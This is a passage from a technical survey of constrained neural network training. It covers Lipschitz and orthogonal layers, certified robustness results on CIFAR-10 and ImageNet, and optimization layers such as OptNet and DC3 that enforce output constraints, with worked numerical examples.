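This step turns a singular value $\sigma$ into $\sigma+\beta\sigma(1-\sigma^2)$, so values below 1 grow and values above 1 shrink. Repeating it would make the matrix orthogonal, provided the starting values are not too large. Cisse and colleagues take only one step per update, with $\beta=0.0003$ on CIFAR, which moves a singular value of 2 to 1.9982. For large fully connected layers, they update only a random 30% of the rows. The singular values ended up close to 1, but the method does not guarantee that they stay below it. In convolutional networks, the extra step adds almost no computation.

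On clean CIFAR-10 images, the Parseval network reached 96.28% accuracy, against 95.63% for an ordinary network. With perturbations about 1% as long as the image vector, it scored 81.76% against 76.62%. These tests used only FGSM, the one-step attack. Tsuzuku and colleagues later ran a 100-step attack by Carlini and Wagner on networks trained to read house numbers in street photographs, and measured these accuracies:

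| Size of perturbation | Weight decay | Parseval network | Spectral-norm penalty | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 98.31% | 98.30% | 98.27% | 96.38% |
| 0.2 | 72.38% | 71.35% | 73.66% | 86.90% |
| 0.5 | 20.98% | 17.92% | 20.35% | 55.11% |
| 1.0 | 2.02% | 0.94% | 1.39% | 17.69% |

The Parseval network did no better than plain weight decay. One reason, according to Tsuzuku and colleagues, is batch normalization, which rescales each feature to a standard size and so undoes any shrinking of the weights before it. Another is that none of the first three methods is designed to enlarge the margin.

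Their own method, Lipschitz-margin training, does both. It computes a bound $L$ for the whole network, including the normalization layers, and adds $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every logit except the correct one before computing the loss, where $c$ is the radius the designer wants. If $L=1$ and the logits are 5.0 for the correct class and 3.6 for the runner-up, setting $c=0.5$ raises the runner-up to 4.31, and the correct class still wins. Setting $c=1$ raises it to 5.01, and the example counts as an error until the margin grows or $L$ falls. If $c$ is too large, the best solution is a network that gives the same output for every image. The method sets no cap on $L$ either, so the certificate still depends on what training achieves.

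### Projection and conditional gradients

A hard cap removes this uncertainty. Gouk and colleagues cap the norm of each layer and enforce the caps by projection after every gradient step. One way to bring a weight matrix back within its cap is to divide it by the factor by which its norm exceeds the cap. With a cap of 1, $\operatorname{diag}(10,0.1)$ becomes $\operatorname{diag}(1,0.01)$. Lowering the singular values above 1 to 1 and leaving the rest alone instead gives $\operatorname{diag}(1,0.1)$, the nearest matrix within the cap. This requires a full singular value decomposition, whose running time grows with the cube of the matrix size, while rescaling requires only the norm.

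If each layer's Lipschitz constant is capped at $\lambda$, a plain network of $l$ layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\lambda^l$ throughout training. This bound holds up to rounding error for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, while for the spectral norm it depends on the accuracy of the power iteration. Gouk and colleagues designed the method to improve generalization, not to produce large certified radii.

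Conditional gradient methods never leave the permitted set, so they have nothing to project. At each step they find the matrix $S$ within the cap that would lower the loss the most if the loss were linear. Then they move a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards it:

$$S=\arg\min_{\|S\|\le\rho}\langle\nabla\ell(W),S\rangle,\qquad W\leftarrow(1-\gamma)W+\gamma S.$$

The line segment between two points in a norm ball stays inside the ball, so the new $W$ satisfies the cap automatically. Suppose the spectral norm is capped at 1, $W=\operatorname{diag}(0.5,0.5)$ and the gradient is $\operatorname{diag}(4,-1)$. Then $S=\operatorname{diag}(-1,1)$, and a step with $\gamma=0.1$ gives $0.9W+0.1S=\operatorname{diag}(0.35,0.55)$.

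The computation needed to find $S$ depends on the norm. For an $\ell_1$ cap, $S$ has a single nonzero entry, at the weight with the largest gradient, and finding it takes one pass through the gradient. For the spectral norm, $S=-\rho\,UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the gradient's singular value decomposition. Finding $S$ then requires computing that decomposition or using a faster approximation.

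Ravi and colleagues proposed this approach for deep networks in 2018 and proved that it converges. For a non-convex loss, convergence means only that training settles where no small permitted move would help, which need not be a good network. *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs* (2025) applies conditional gradients to spectral-norm balls and trains language models with up to 3 billion parameters. (The LMO, or linear minimization oracle, is the routine that finds $S$.)

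Those caps limit each weight matrix but don't certify the language model as a whole. Its attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, and Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The product bound therefore doesn't apply.

### Orthogonal layers

A matrix is orthogonal if $W^\top W=I$. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so all its singular values equal 1. A stack of orthogonal layers therefore has a product bound of 1, which is exact if there are no activations between the layers. Unlike $\operatorname{diag}(10,0.1)$, an orthogonal matrix doesn't stretch any direction more than another.

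Most designs compute $W$ from unconstrained numbers $\theta$ with a formula that always returns an orthogonal matrix. Trockman and Kolter used the Cayley transform in 2021:

$$W=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1},\qquad A=\theta-\theta^\top.$$

With $\theta=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$, the transform gives $W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$, which is a rotation. Gradient descent can change $\theta$ freely, and $W$ remains orthogonal. Each training step requires a matrix inversion. For a convolution, the method first applies a Fourier transform and then inverts one matrix per frequency. Once training ends, a designer can store the inverses.

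Brau and colleagues review several later designs:

- SOC computes the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^\top$ with a truncated series. For convolutions, it has to repeat this calculation for every input.
- AOL rescales the columns of $\theta$ with sums taken from $\theta^\top\theta$. It needs no inversion, and the resulting matrix has a norm of at most 1 but need not be orthogonal.
- BRO uses the reflection $I-2\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$, which inverts a smaller matrix if $\theta$ has few columns.
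- SLL builds the activation function into a residual layer and keeps the layer as a whole 1-Lipschitz.

The constraints can add little computing time. *Orthogonium* (2025), which describes a software library of such layers, reports a slowdown of about 10% compared with unconstrained convolutions on ImageNet-scale tasks. ImageNet is a much larger image collection than CIFAR-10, and the version normally used has a thousand classes.

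Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, drop the formula and update the orthogonal matrix $W$ directly. Their optimizer removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, then multiplies $W$ by the exponential of a small matrix, which amounts to a slight rotation. Because the steps are small, a short series approximates the exponential well, and the overhead is at most five matrix multiplications per update. The truncation errors accumulate, so the optimizer replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch, or pass through the training data. Hu and colleagues call this "constraint-free" because the optimizer works without a separate parameter $\theta$, although the weights must still be orthogonal.

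Orthogonality also restricts the architecture. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and possibly change its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts of some of its channels. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with 1 billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch, while an earlier network built from BRO layers took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters. These times are converted to one machine with eight H100 processors.

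LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, which makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on the numerical accuracy of the whole process.

### Semidefinite constraints

The product bound throws away all information about how successive layers fit together. LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps some of it. The method starts from a property of ReLU. If the input of a unit changes by $\Delta z$, its output changes by some $\Delta a$ with

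$$(\Delta a)^2\le\Delta a\,\Delta z.$$

LipSDP gives each unit's inequality a weight $t_i\ge0$ and collects these weights in a diagonal matrix $T$. For a network $W_2\operatorname{ReLU}(W_1x)$, it then finds the smallest $\rho$ for which some $T$ satisfies

$$\begin{pmatrix}-\rho I & W_1^\top T\\ T\,W_1 & W_2^\top W_2-2T\end{pmatrix}\preceq0.$$

The symbol $\preceq0$ means that $v^\top Qv\le0$ for every vector $v$, where $Q$ is the matrix on the left. If $v$ consists of an input change $\Delta x$ and the resulting changes $\Delta a$, this condition and the ReLU inequalities together imply

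$$\|W_2\,\Delta a\|_2^2\le\rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2.$$

The Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt\rho$. With $W_1=\operatorname{diag}(10,0.1)$ and $W_2=\operatorname{diag}(0.1,10)$, choosing $T=\operatorname{diag}(0.01,100)$ gives $\rho=1$, and the bound $\sqrt\rho=1$ equals the true constant. The product of the layers' spectral norms gives a bound of 100.

Finding $\rho$ and $T$ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can solve to any desired accuracy. But the matrix has a row for every input and hidden unit, and the solving time grows much faster than the matrix's size, so LipSDP is practical only for fairly small networks. It also certifies a trained network without making it more robust.

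In 2021, Pauli and colleagues added the same kind of constraint to training. Their method alternates between lowering the loss and solving a semidefinite program. One version penalizes the Lipschitz bound, and another keeps it below a chosen value throughout training. Solving these programs repeatedly takes a lot of computation. Wang and Manchester avoided this in 2023 with "Sandwich" layers, which use a version of the Cayley transform to produce weights that automatically satisfy the semidefinite condition, so training needs no solver.

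### Certified accuracy

A network can satisfy a Lipschitz constraint on its weights without being accurate, since an orthogonal network satisfies the constraint even before training. Together with the margin at a particular image, the constraint guarantees that the prediction for that image is stable, whether or not it is correct.

Certified accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least $\varepsilon$. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If they are independent draws that were not used to design the network, Hoeffding's inequality puts the certified accuracy on new images within 1.4 percentage points of the measured figure with 95% probability. If the data distribution changes, this estimate no longer applies, but the certificate for each image still holds.

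Training a 1-Lipschitz network must increase its margins. Brau and colleagues warn that without a suitable loss, the certificates are correct but close to zero. A common choice is cross-entropy with an offset subtracted from the correct logit, as in Lipschitz-margin training. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) achieves a similar effect by adding an extra class, which the network predicts whenever the margin is too small for the desired radius.

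Hu and colleagues report the following CIFAR-10 results for $\ell_2$ perturbations. Some networks also trained on images from a generative model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21M | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136M | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
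| BRO (2025) | 68M | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256M | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Cayley, larger network | 68M | Yes | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| BRO | 68M | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The choice of orthogonal layer matters less than the other changes. With a larger network and generated images, the Cayley layers of 2021 come within a percentage point of the BRO layers of 2025 at every radius. More data helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table but the best certified accuracy at radius 108/255 among the networks without generated images.

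These figures are not comparable with the RobustBench results for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. The largest radius in the table, 108/255, is only 0.42. An $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255 allows a change of 36 levels in one colour value, or about 0.65 of a level in each of them.

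On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for a small and a large radius:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | $\ell_2$ radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 45.6% | 36/255 | 35.0% |
| BRO | 86M | No | 49.3% | 36/255 | 37.6% |
| BRO | 86M | Yes | 52.3% | 36/255 | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
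| LiResNet | 51M | No | 18.8% | 1 | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 percentage points at the smaller radius, which holds when their network is compared with others trained without generated images. Their network is half a point better than the BRO network trained with them, and has more than 20 times as many parameters. The improvement at radius 1 is clearer, but the network still leaves more than three quarters of the images uncertified or misclassified.

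*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading approaches to certified $\ell_2$ robustness. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. It works with any classifier, but *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* notes that one certificate can take up to 100,000 runs of the network and that researchers typically accept a false-certificate rate of about 0.1%. A Lipschitz certificate takes one run and has no sampling error.

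### Expressiveness

In 2018, Huster and colleagues objected that the usual layer-by-layer bounds exclude some simple functions. One is $|x|$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as $\operatorname{ReLU}(x)+\operatorname{ReLU}(-x)$. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x,-x)$, and the second adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2. If each norm may be at most 1, the same construction gives only $|x|/2$. Brau and colleagues cite a general version of this result by Anil, Lucas and Grosse. With norms of at most 1, a network can keep a slope of 1 only if no layer shrinks changes in its input, but ReLU removes any change in a unit that it sets to zero.

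In 2019, Anil and colleagues therefore proposed a different activation function, GroupSort, which divides the units into groups and sorts the values in each group without discarding any. To compute $|x|$, the first layer outputs $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, GroupSort puts the larger value first, and the last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$. The result is exactly $|x|$, and both layers have norm 1.

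Anil and colleagues also proved that norm-capped GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Brau and colleagues note that the proof uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm and doesn't transfer directly to the $\ell_2$ norm used in the certificates. They also cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function even with ReLU. Both theorems cover functions with a single output. A classifier with many classes needs several outputs, and Brau and colleagues know of no general result for that case.

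In a broader reply in 2022, Béthune and colleagues argued that a classifier needs to make the right decisions, and that a Lipschitz cap does not prevent this. Dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant $L$ makes it 1-Lipschitz and, like the rescaling in the linear example, changes neither its predictions nor its certified radii. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) similarly argues that a large constant is acceptable if the network separates the classes well.

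The loss does change, however, because a 1-Lipschitz network can't make its logits differ by much between nearby images. Its cross-entropy may stay high even when every prediction is correct. Designers compensate by dividing the logits by an adjustable temperature. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

These replies answer the objection about what a constrained network can represent, but they don't show that training will find a good one. Part of the shortfall on ImageNet seems to come from the networks being too small. When Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer LipNeXt network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels on a 400-class subset, clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less, since going from 64 to 128 layers at a width of 2,048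 raised clean accuracy by half a percentage point and left certified accuracy almost unchanged.

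## Constraints on activations and outputs, and the cost of general constraints

Capping a network's weights limits how quickly its output can change with its input, but some applications need limits on the output itself. For example, a network that schedules power stations has to output a plan in which supply meets demand throughout the grid.

Robey and colleagues divide earlier constrained methods into those for restricted classes of constraints and those for more general constraints, which they say need more computation. This division describes fairly well which constraints each method can express. However, the amount of computation depends mostly on whether the network must solve an optimization problem for every input, and the guarantee depends on whether the constraint acts on the output or only on the training loss.

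### Constraints that only guide training

The simplest way to encourage a network to satisfy an output constraint is to add a penalty for violations to the training loss. The trained network can still violate the constraint on a new input.

Pathak, Krähenbühl and Darrell (2015), in *Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks for Weakly Supervised Segmentation*, use constraints to make up for missing labels. Their task is to label every pixel of an image with the kind of object it shows. Labelling pixels by hand is expensive, so their training images come only with tags such as "car". For each pixel $i$, the network outputs a probability $q_i(l)$ for every label $l$, and the tags become linear inequalities on the sums of these probabilities over all $n$ pixels:

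- the total for a label without a tag must be zero;
- the total for a tagged label must be at least $0.05n$;
- the total for the background must lie between $0.3n$ and $0.7n$.

These conditions are convex in the probabilities but not in the weights, so they are hard to enforce on the network directly. Pathak and colleagues therefore introduce a second set of probabilities $p_i(l)$, which must satisfy the inequalities. Each training step first finds the $p$ closest to the network's output, then moves the network's output towards $p$ with an ordinary gradient step, treating $p$ as the correct labelling.

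Finding $p$ is a convex problem. With a single lower limit on the label "car", the solution multiplies the odds of "car" at every pixel by $e^{\nu}$, where $\nu\ge0$ is a multiplier that grows while the limit is violated. If the network gives every pixel a 0.02 probability of "car" and the average must be at least 0.05, then $\nu\approx0.95$, which multiplies the odds by 2.58 and raises each probability to 0.05. Finding the multipliers usually takes fewer than 50 iterations.

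Some constraints may conflict, so Pathak and colleagues allow violations with a penalty, which caps the multiplier. For tagged objects the cap is 2. If the network gives "car" a probability of only 0.001, a multiplier of 2 raises it by a factor of about $e^2$, to about 0.007, and even $p$ falls short of the constraint's limit.

The network's output is only trained to match $p$, so it is not guaranteed to satisfy the constraint. New images also have no tags, so nobody can write down the constraint for them. The training procedure is partly heuristic too. Alternating between the two steps reliably lowers the objective only if $p$ stays fixed until the gradient steps have made progress, but Pathak and colleagues recompute $p$ at every step because training then converges faster.

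### Layers that cannot produce a forbidden output

A designer can instead build a layer whose outputs always satisfy the constraint. Softmax always outputs a probability distribution, for example, and ReLU always outputs non-negative numbers. *Homogeneous Linear Inequality Constraints for Neural Network Activations* (Frerix, Nießner and Cremers, 2019) shows how to build such a layer for any constraint of the form $Av\le0$, where $v$ is a vector of activations and $A$ is a fixed matrix. Constraints of this form can require the entries of $v$ to increase from first to last, for example, or to form a convex curve.

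The set $Av\le0$ is a cone, so multiplying an allowed vector by a positive number gives another allowed vector. By a classical theorem of Minkowski and Weyl, the cone consists of all non-negative combinations of finitely many vectors $r_1,\dots,r_s$, called rays. The layer computes ordinary unconstrained numbers $c_j$ and outputs

$$v=\sum_{j=1}^{s}|c_j|\,r_j.$$

Suppose the constraints are $v_1\ge0$ and $v_2\ge v_1$. The rays are $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. If the layer computes $c=(-0.5,0.3)$, the output is $0.5\,(1,1)+0.3\,(0,1)=(0.5,0.8)$, which satisfies both inequalities. Across all choices of $c$, the possible outputs are exactly the allowed vectors, so ordinary gradient descent can train the network. The constraints hold throughout training and on every later input, without a solver.

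The step that takes the most computation happens before training, when an algorithm converts $A$ into rays by adding one inequality at a time. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of inequalities and dimensions. Even a simple constraint can be unsuitable, such as limiting each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to the range from $-1$ to 1, which defines a box with $2^{784}$ corners. Frerix and colleagues handle this box separately by dividing $v$ by its largest absolute entry whenever that entry exceeds 1, which keeps $v$ in the cone. For general inequalities $Av\le b$, the layer also needs the corners of the allowed set, and training converged slowly when they tried this.

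Frerix and colleagues tested their layer on MNIST images divided into a checkerboard of 16 tiles, whose average brightness must alternate between above and below the midpoint. Converting this constraint took less than a second and produced 1,552 rays. In one test, the network had to output the allowed image nearest to a given digit. Its best average error was within 9% of the optimum. A network trained without the constraint, whose outputs a solver then projected onto the allowed set, came within 1%. They report that their layer is up to 100 times faster than this projection. The layer guarantees that outputs satisfy the constraint, but not that they are close to the optimum.

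### Optimization layers

An optimization layer runs a solver inside the network. Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, use a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

$$v^\star=\arg\min_v\;\tfrac12 v^\top Qv+q^\top v\quad\text{subject to}\quad Av=b,\;\;Gv\le h.$$

With $Q=I$ and $q=-u$, the solution is the allowed point nearest to $u$. The layer then works as a projection:

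1. The earlier layers propose a point $u$.
2. The solver finds the nearest allowed point $v^\star$.
3. The next layer, or the loss, receives $v^\star$ in place of $u$.
4. During training, the derivatives of the solver's optimality conditions turn the gradient with respect to $v^\star$ into a gradient with respect to $u$.

Suppose the allowed set is the half-plane $v_1+v_2\le1$ and the network proposes $u=(0.9,0.7)$. With $g=(1,1)$, the optimality conditions include

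$$v-u+\nu g=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nu\,(g\cdot v-1)=0,$$

where $\nu\ge0$ is the multiplier of the constraint. The first equation means that the solver may move $u$ only at right angles to the boundary. The second means that it moves $u$ only as far as the boundary, or not at all if $u$ is already allowed. Here the coordinates add up to 1.6, which is 0.6 too much. Subtracting 0.3 from each gives $\nu=0.3$ and $v^\star=(0.6,0.4)$.

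For the gradient, one differentiates both equations:

$$dv-du+g\,d\nu=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad(g\cdot v-1)\,d\nu+\nu\,g\cdot dv=0.$$

Since $v^\star$ lies on the boundary, $g\cdot v-1=0$, and since $\nu$ is positive, $g\cdot dv$ must be zero. A small change in $u$ can therefore move the output only along the boundary. Solving the two equations gives

$$dv=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}du.$$

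Raising $u_1$ by 0.1 changes the output by $(0.05,-0.05)$, to $(0.65,0.35)$. Projecting the new proposal $(1.0,0.7)$ from scratch gives the same point.

In the backward pass, a loss gradient of $(1,0)$ at $v^\star$ becomes $(0.5,-0.5)$ at $u$. A loss gradient of $(1,1)$ becomes $(0,0)$ because it is perpendicular to the boundary. The earlier layers then receive no training signal, even though their output $u$ violates the constraint. If $u$ lies strictly inside the half-plane, the layer leaves both $u$ and the gradient unchanged.

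Exactly on the boundary, both $\nu$ and $g\cdot v-1$ are zero, so the second differentiated equation reduces to $0=0$ and places no constraint on the derivatives. Amos and Kolter prove that if $Q$ is positive definite and the rows of $A$ are linearly independent, the solution is differentiable except on a set of measure zero.

The same calculation gives derivatives with respect to $Q$, $q$, $A$, $b$, $G$ and $h$, so the layer can also learn its constraints during training. Amos and Kolter trained such a layer on 9,000 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles without giving it the rules. It learned most of them within three passes through the data and did far better on 1,000 new puzzles than a ten-layer convolutional network, which overfitted. However, the solver's output satisfies the learned constraints, which may differ from the true rules.

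Learning the program can also give poor results. In a signal-denoising task, learning the layer's matrix from random values gave a test error of 53.3, worse than the 29.8 of an ordinary fully connected network. Starting from a standard method's matrix and tuning it through the layer lowered the error from 16.5 to 14.4.

### Solver cost and more general constraints

The solver in *OptNet* repeatedly factorizes matrices, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of variables or constraints. The time for an ordinary fully connected layer grows with the square of its width. A tenfold increase in size therefore multiplies the solver's time by about 1,000 and the ordinary layer's by about 100. The backward pass reuses the last factorization and adds very little time. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit below 1,000 dimensions, and much lower for real-time use. The ten class scores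 of a CIFAR-10 classifier are well within that limit, but the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image exceed it.

Their solver took 0.18 seconds on a graphics processor for a batch of 128 problems with 100 variables and 100 inequalities each. Gurobi, a commercial solver, took 4.7 seconds on a four-core processor. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 391 such batches, so a layer of this size would add about 70 seconds to each pass through the data. Adversarial training with seven attack steps runs the network eight times per update, which would raise the added time to more than nine minutes.

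Quadratic programs allow only linear constraints. They can't express a cap on Euclidean length, $\|v\|_2\le1$, although the allowed set is convex. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, extend the approach to a much larger class of convex problems. A designer writes the problem in near-mathematical notation, and their software converts it to a cone program:

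$$\min_v\;c^\top v\quad\text{subject to}\quad b-Av\in\mathcal K.$$

Here $\mathcal K$ is a combination of standard cones. One of them contains all pairs $(t,v)$ with $\|v\|_2\le t$, so the length cap becomes the condition that $(1,v)$ is in this cone. A solver finds the solution, and the layer differentiates the optimality conditions as before. At points where the derivative doesn't exist, the layer substitutes a least-squares solution, which Agrawal and colleagues call a heuristic.

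The software accepts only problems that follow a set of rules called disciplined parametrized programming. Under these rules, users build complicated expressions from functions whose curvature is known. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures* explains that this lets software verify the problem's structure systematically.

Agrawal and colleagues present the rules as a restriction of an older set, since every problem that satisfies the new rules also satisfies the old ones, but not vice versa. The 2024 overview instead describes them as an extension of that set. The restriction saves time because the software can analyse the problem once and then update it for each input with a single sparse matrix multiplication. For a logistic regression problem, this cut the conversion time from 18.9 to 1.49 milliseconds.

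More general constraints did not always make the layer slower. On a dense quadratic program with 128 variables and 128 inequalities, Agrawal and colleagues' layer was competitive with the *OptNet* solver, even though the layer ran on a CPU and *OptNet* could use a GPU. On a larger problem with 1,024 variables and 99% of the matrix entries zero, the layer was about five times faster because the *OptNet* solver can't exploit the zeros. Robey and colleagues' division of methods by how much computation they need therefore doesn't hold between these two. Both are computationally demanding compared with Frerix and colleagues' rays because they solve a new problem for every input.

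Robey and colleagues' other example of a general but computationally demanding method is a constrained training algorithm for feedforward networks, which Karras and Perantonis published in 1995. Their restricted group also includes the conditional gradient method for weights and a 2018 paper by Chen and colleagues, which used constrained networks to approximate model predictive control, a method that plans several steps ahead before each action. Output constraints suit control well because actuators have physical limits. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' examples, a convex layer keeps every control command within a ball of radius 1. Training started from a standard controller designed without regard to this limit and lowered the average cost by roughly 40%.

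### Completion and correction

*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) avoids running a full solver. Its network takes the data $x$ of an optimization problem and must output a good solution $v$ that satisfies the equalities $h_x(v)=0$ and inequalities $g_x(v)\le0$. The constraints may be non-convex.

The first step, completion, enforces the equalities. If $v$ has 100 entries and there are 50 independent equalities, the network outputs only 50 entries, and the layer solves the equalities for the other 50. It can calculate these directly if the equalities are linear, but nonlinear equalities require an iterative method such as Newton's, and the layer then obtains gradients by differentiating the equalities.

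The second step, correction, reduces any violation of the inequalities by gradient descent. It changes the entries that the network outputs and adjusts the others so that the equalities still hold. Suppose the constraints are $v_1+v_2=1$ and $v_1\le0.6$, and the network outputs $v_1=0.8$. Completion gives $v_2=0.2$. This point violates the inequality by 0.2, and the gradient of the squared violation is 0.4. A step of size 0.25 moves the point to $(0.7,0.3)$ and halves the violation. The next step gives $(0.65,0.35)$. After ten steps, the violation is about 0.0002, and the sum is still exactly 1.

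Donti and colleagues state that the correction is certain to converge if the constraints are linear. This guarantee applies in the limit of infinitely many steps, but they used ten for their simpler problems and five for power grids. With nonlinear constraints, the correction can get stuck. For example, if the constraint is $v^2\ge1$ and the network outputs $v=0$, the gradient of the squared violation is zero, so the point never moves. To make such failures less likely, DC3 also penalizes violations during training, so that the correction starts close to the allowed set.

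Their first test used quadratic programs with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. A lower objective is better, and each violation is the largest in a problem, averaged over the 833 test problems:

| Method | Objective | Equality violation | Inequality violation | Time for all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSQP, a specialized solver | −15.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.002 s |
| The *OptNet* solver | −15.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.335 s |
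| DC3 | −13.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.017 s |
| DC3 without correction during training | −1.39 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.017 s |
| DC3 without the penalty | −21.84 | 0.00 | 23.83 | 0.017 s |
| Ordinary network with a penalty | −12.57 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.001 s |

DC3 was 78 times faster than the OptNet solver, but its solutions were on average 10.59% worse than the optimum. OSQP's time assumes a separate processor for each of the 833 problems. Without the penalty, ten correction steps alone left large constraint violations, which is the only reason that version had the lowest objective.

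The more realistic test was a power grid with 57 nodes, where the physics of alternating current makes the constraints non-convex. DC3 solved 100 cases in 0.089 seconds, while a conventional solver needed 0.949 seconds even with perfect parallelization. Without a graphics processor, DC3 took 0.906 seconds, nearly as long as the solver. On 97 of the cases, DC3's solutions cost on average 0.22% more than the solver's. On the other three, they cost up to 5.51% less, which Donti and colleagues attribute to slight constraint violations. The average violations in their results round to 0.00, so an average can hide the few cases where a hard constraint fails.

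### Hard-constraint layers since 2024

Later methods try to make constraint layers more exact without the computation that a conventional solver requires. *HardNet* (2024) describes networks that satisfy constraints between input and output by construction, with applications including control policies for safety-critical systems. It also proves that the constraints don't reduce what the networks can express. For projection onto a convex set, the argument is short. Suppose the target function satisfies the constraint and an unconstrained network comes within 0.01 of it everywhere. Projection never moves two points further apart, and it leaves the target function's values unchanged, so the projected network also stays within 0.01. As with the expressiveness theorems for Lipschitz networks, this doesn't mean that training will find such a network. *HardNet* leaves fast projection for more general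 constraints to future work.

*Pinet* (2025) adds a projection layer to the end of any network. The forward pass runs an iterative projection algorithm on the raw output, and the backward pass solves a system of equations for the gradient. The training loss is computed on the projected output, so the network learns to produce raw outputs that have low loss after projection. How closely the final output meets the constraint depends on how far the iterations have converged.

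*FSNet* (2025) starts from the network's prediction and minimizes a function of the constraint violations. Unlike DC3, it doesn't first use the equalities to eliminate variables. It reports negligible violations on convex and non-convex problems and much shorter running times than traditional solvers. Its solutions were as good as the solvers' on convex problems and often better on non-convex ones, where a solver may stop at a local optimum.

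*FSNet* also proves convergence, assuming that the gradient of the violation function changes smoothly and stays large wherever the violation is far from its minimum. The second assumption excludes points such as $v=0$ in the example above, where the violation is large but the gradient is zero. In experiments, the method often worked even on problems that break these assumptions. *FSNet* leaves extremely large problems to future work.

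### What output constraints contribute to robustness

If a layer satisfies its constraint exactly, the constraint holds on adversarial inputs as well as ordinary ones. An attacker can change the output only within the allowed set. This is a useful safety guarantee for a controller whose commands must stay within a fixed range, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone has searched for attacks.

The guarantee is weaker when the constraint depends on the input. In the power-grid problem, supply must match the demand figures the network receives. If an attacker falsifies those figures, the network can return a plan that satisfies every constraint for the false demand but fails on the real grid.

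A classifier's output can satisfy its constraint and still give the wrong class, as with the softmax. Requiring the score of the correct class $y$ to exceed every other score by a margin $m$ would prevent this, but a layer can't enforce that requirement on a new image, because $y$ is what the classifier is supposed to find. If $y$ were given, the requirement would take only $K-1$ linear inequalities, which a quadratic-program layer could enforce quickly.

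A projection layer can be combined with a Lipschitz certificate. Projection onto a fixed convex set has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so adding it to a network doesn't increase the bound $L$. But the projection can reduce the margin. If a constraint caps every score at 0.6, the scores $(0.9,0.7)$ become $(0.6,0.6)$, and the certified radius falls to zero.

Such layers can also make a gradient attack look weaker than it is. In the half-plane example, a loss gradient perpendicular to the boundary vanished when backpropagated through the layer. PGD could stall for this reason even if a harmful perturbation exists, much as it did on the overconfident networks that Croce and Hein tested. An evaluation should therefore include an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack.

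Attackers can use optimization layers too. Agrawal and colleagues treat fitting a logistic regression model as a convex layer whose inputs are 30 training points. Differentiating through the layer shows how moving each point would change the loss on test data. An attacker allowed to shift every coordinate by 0.01 can then use the sign of each derivative to choose the direction. FGSM uses signs in the same way, but it changes the image to be classified, while this attack changes the training data.

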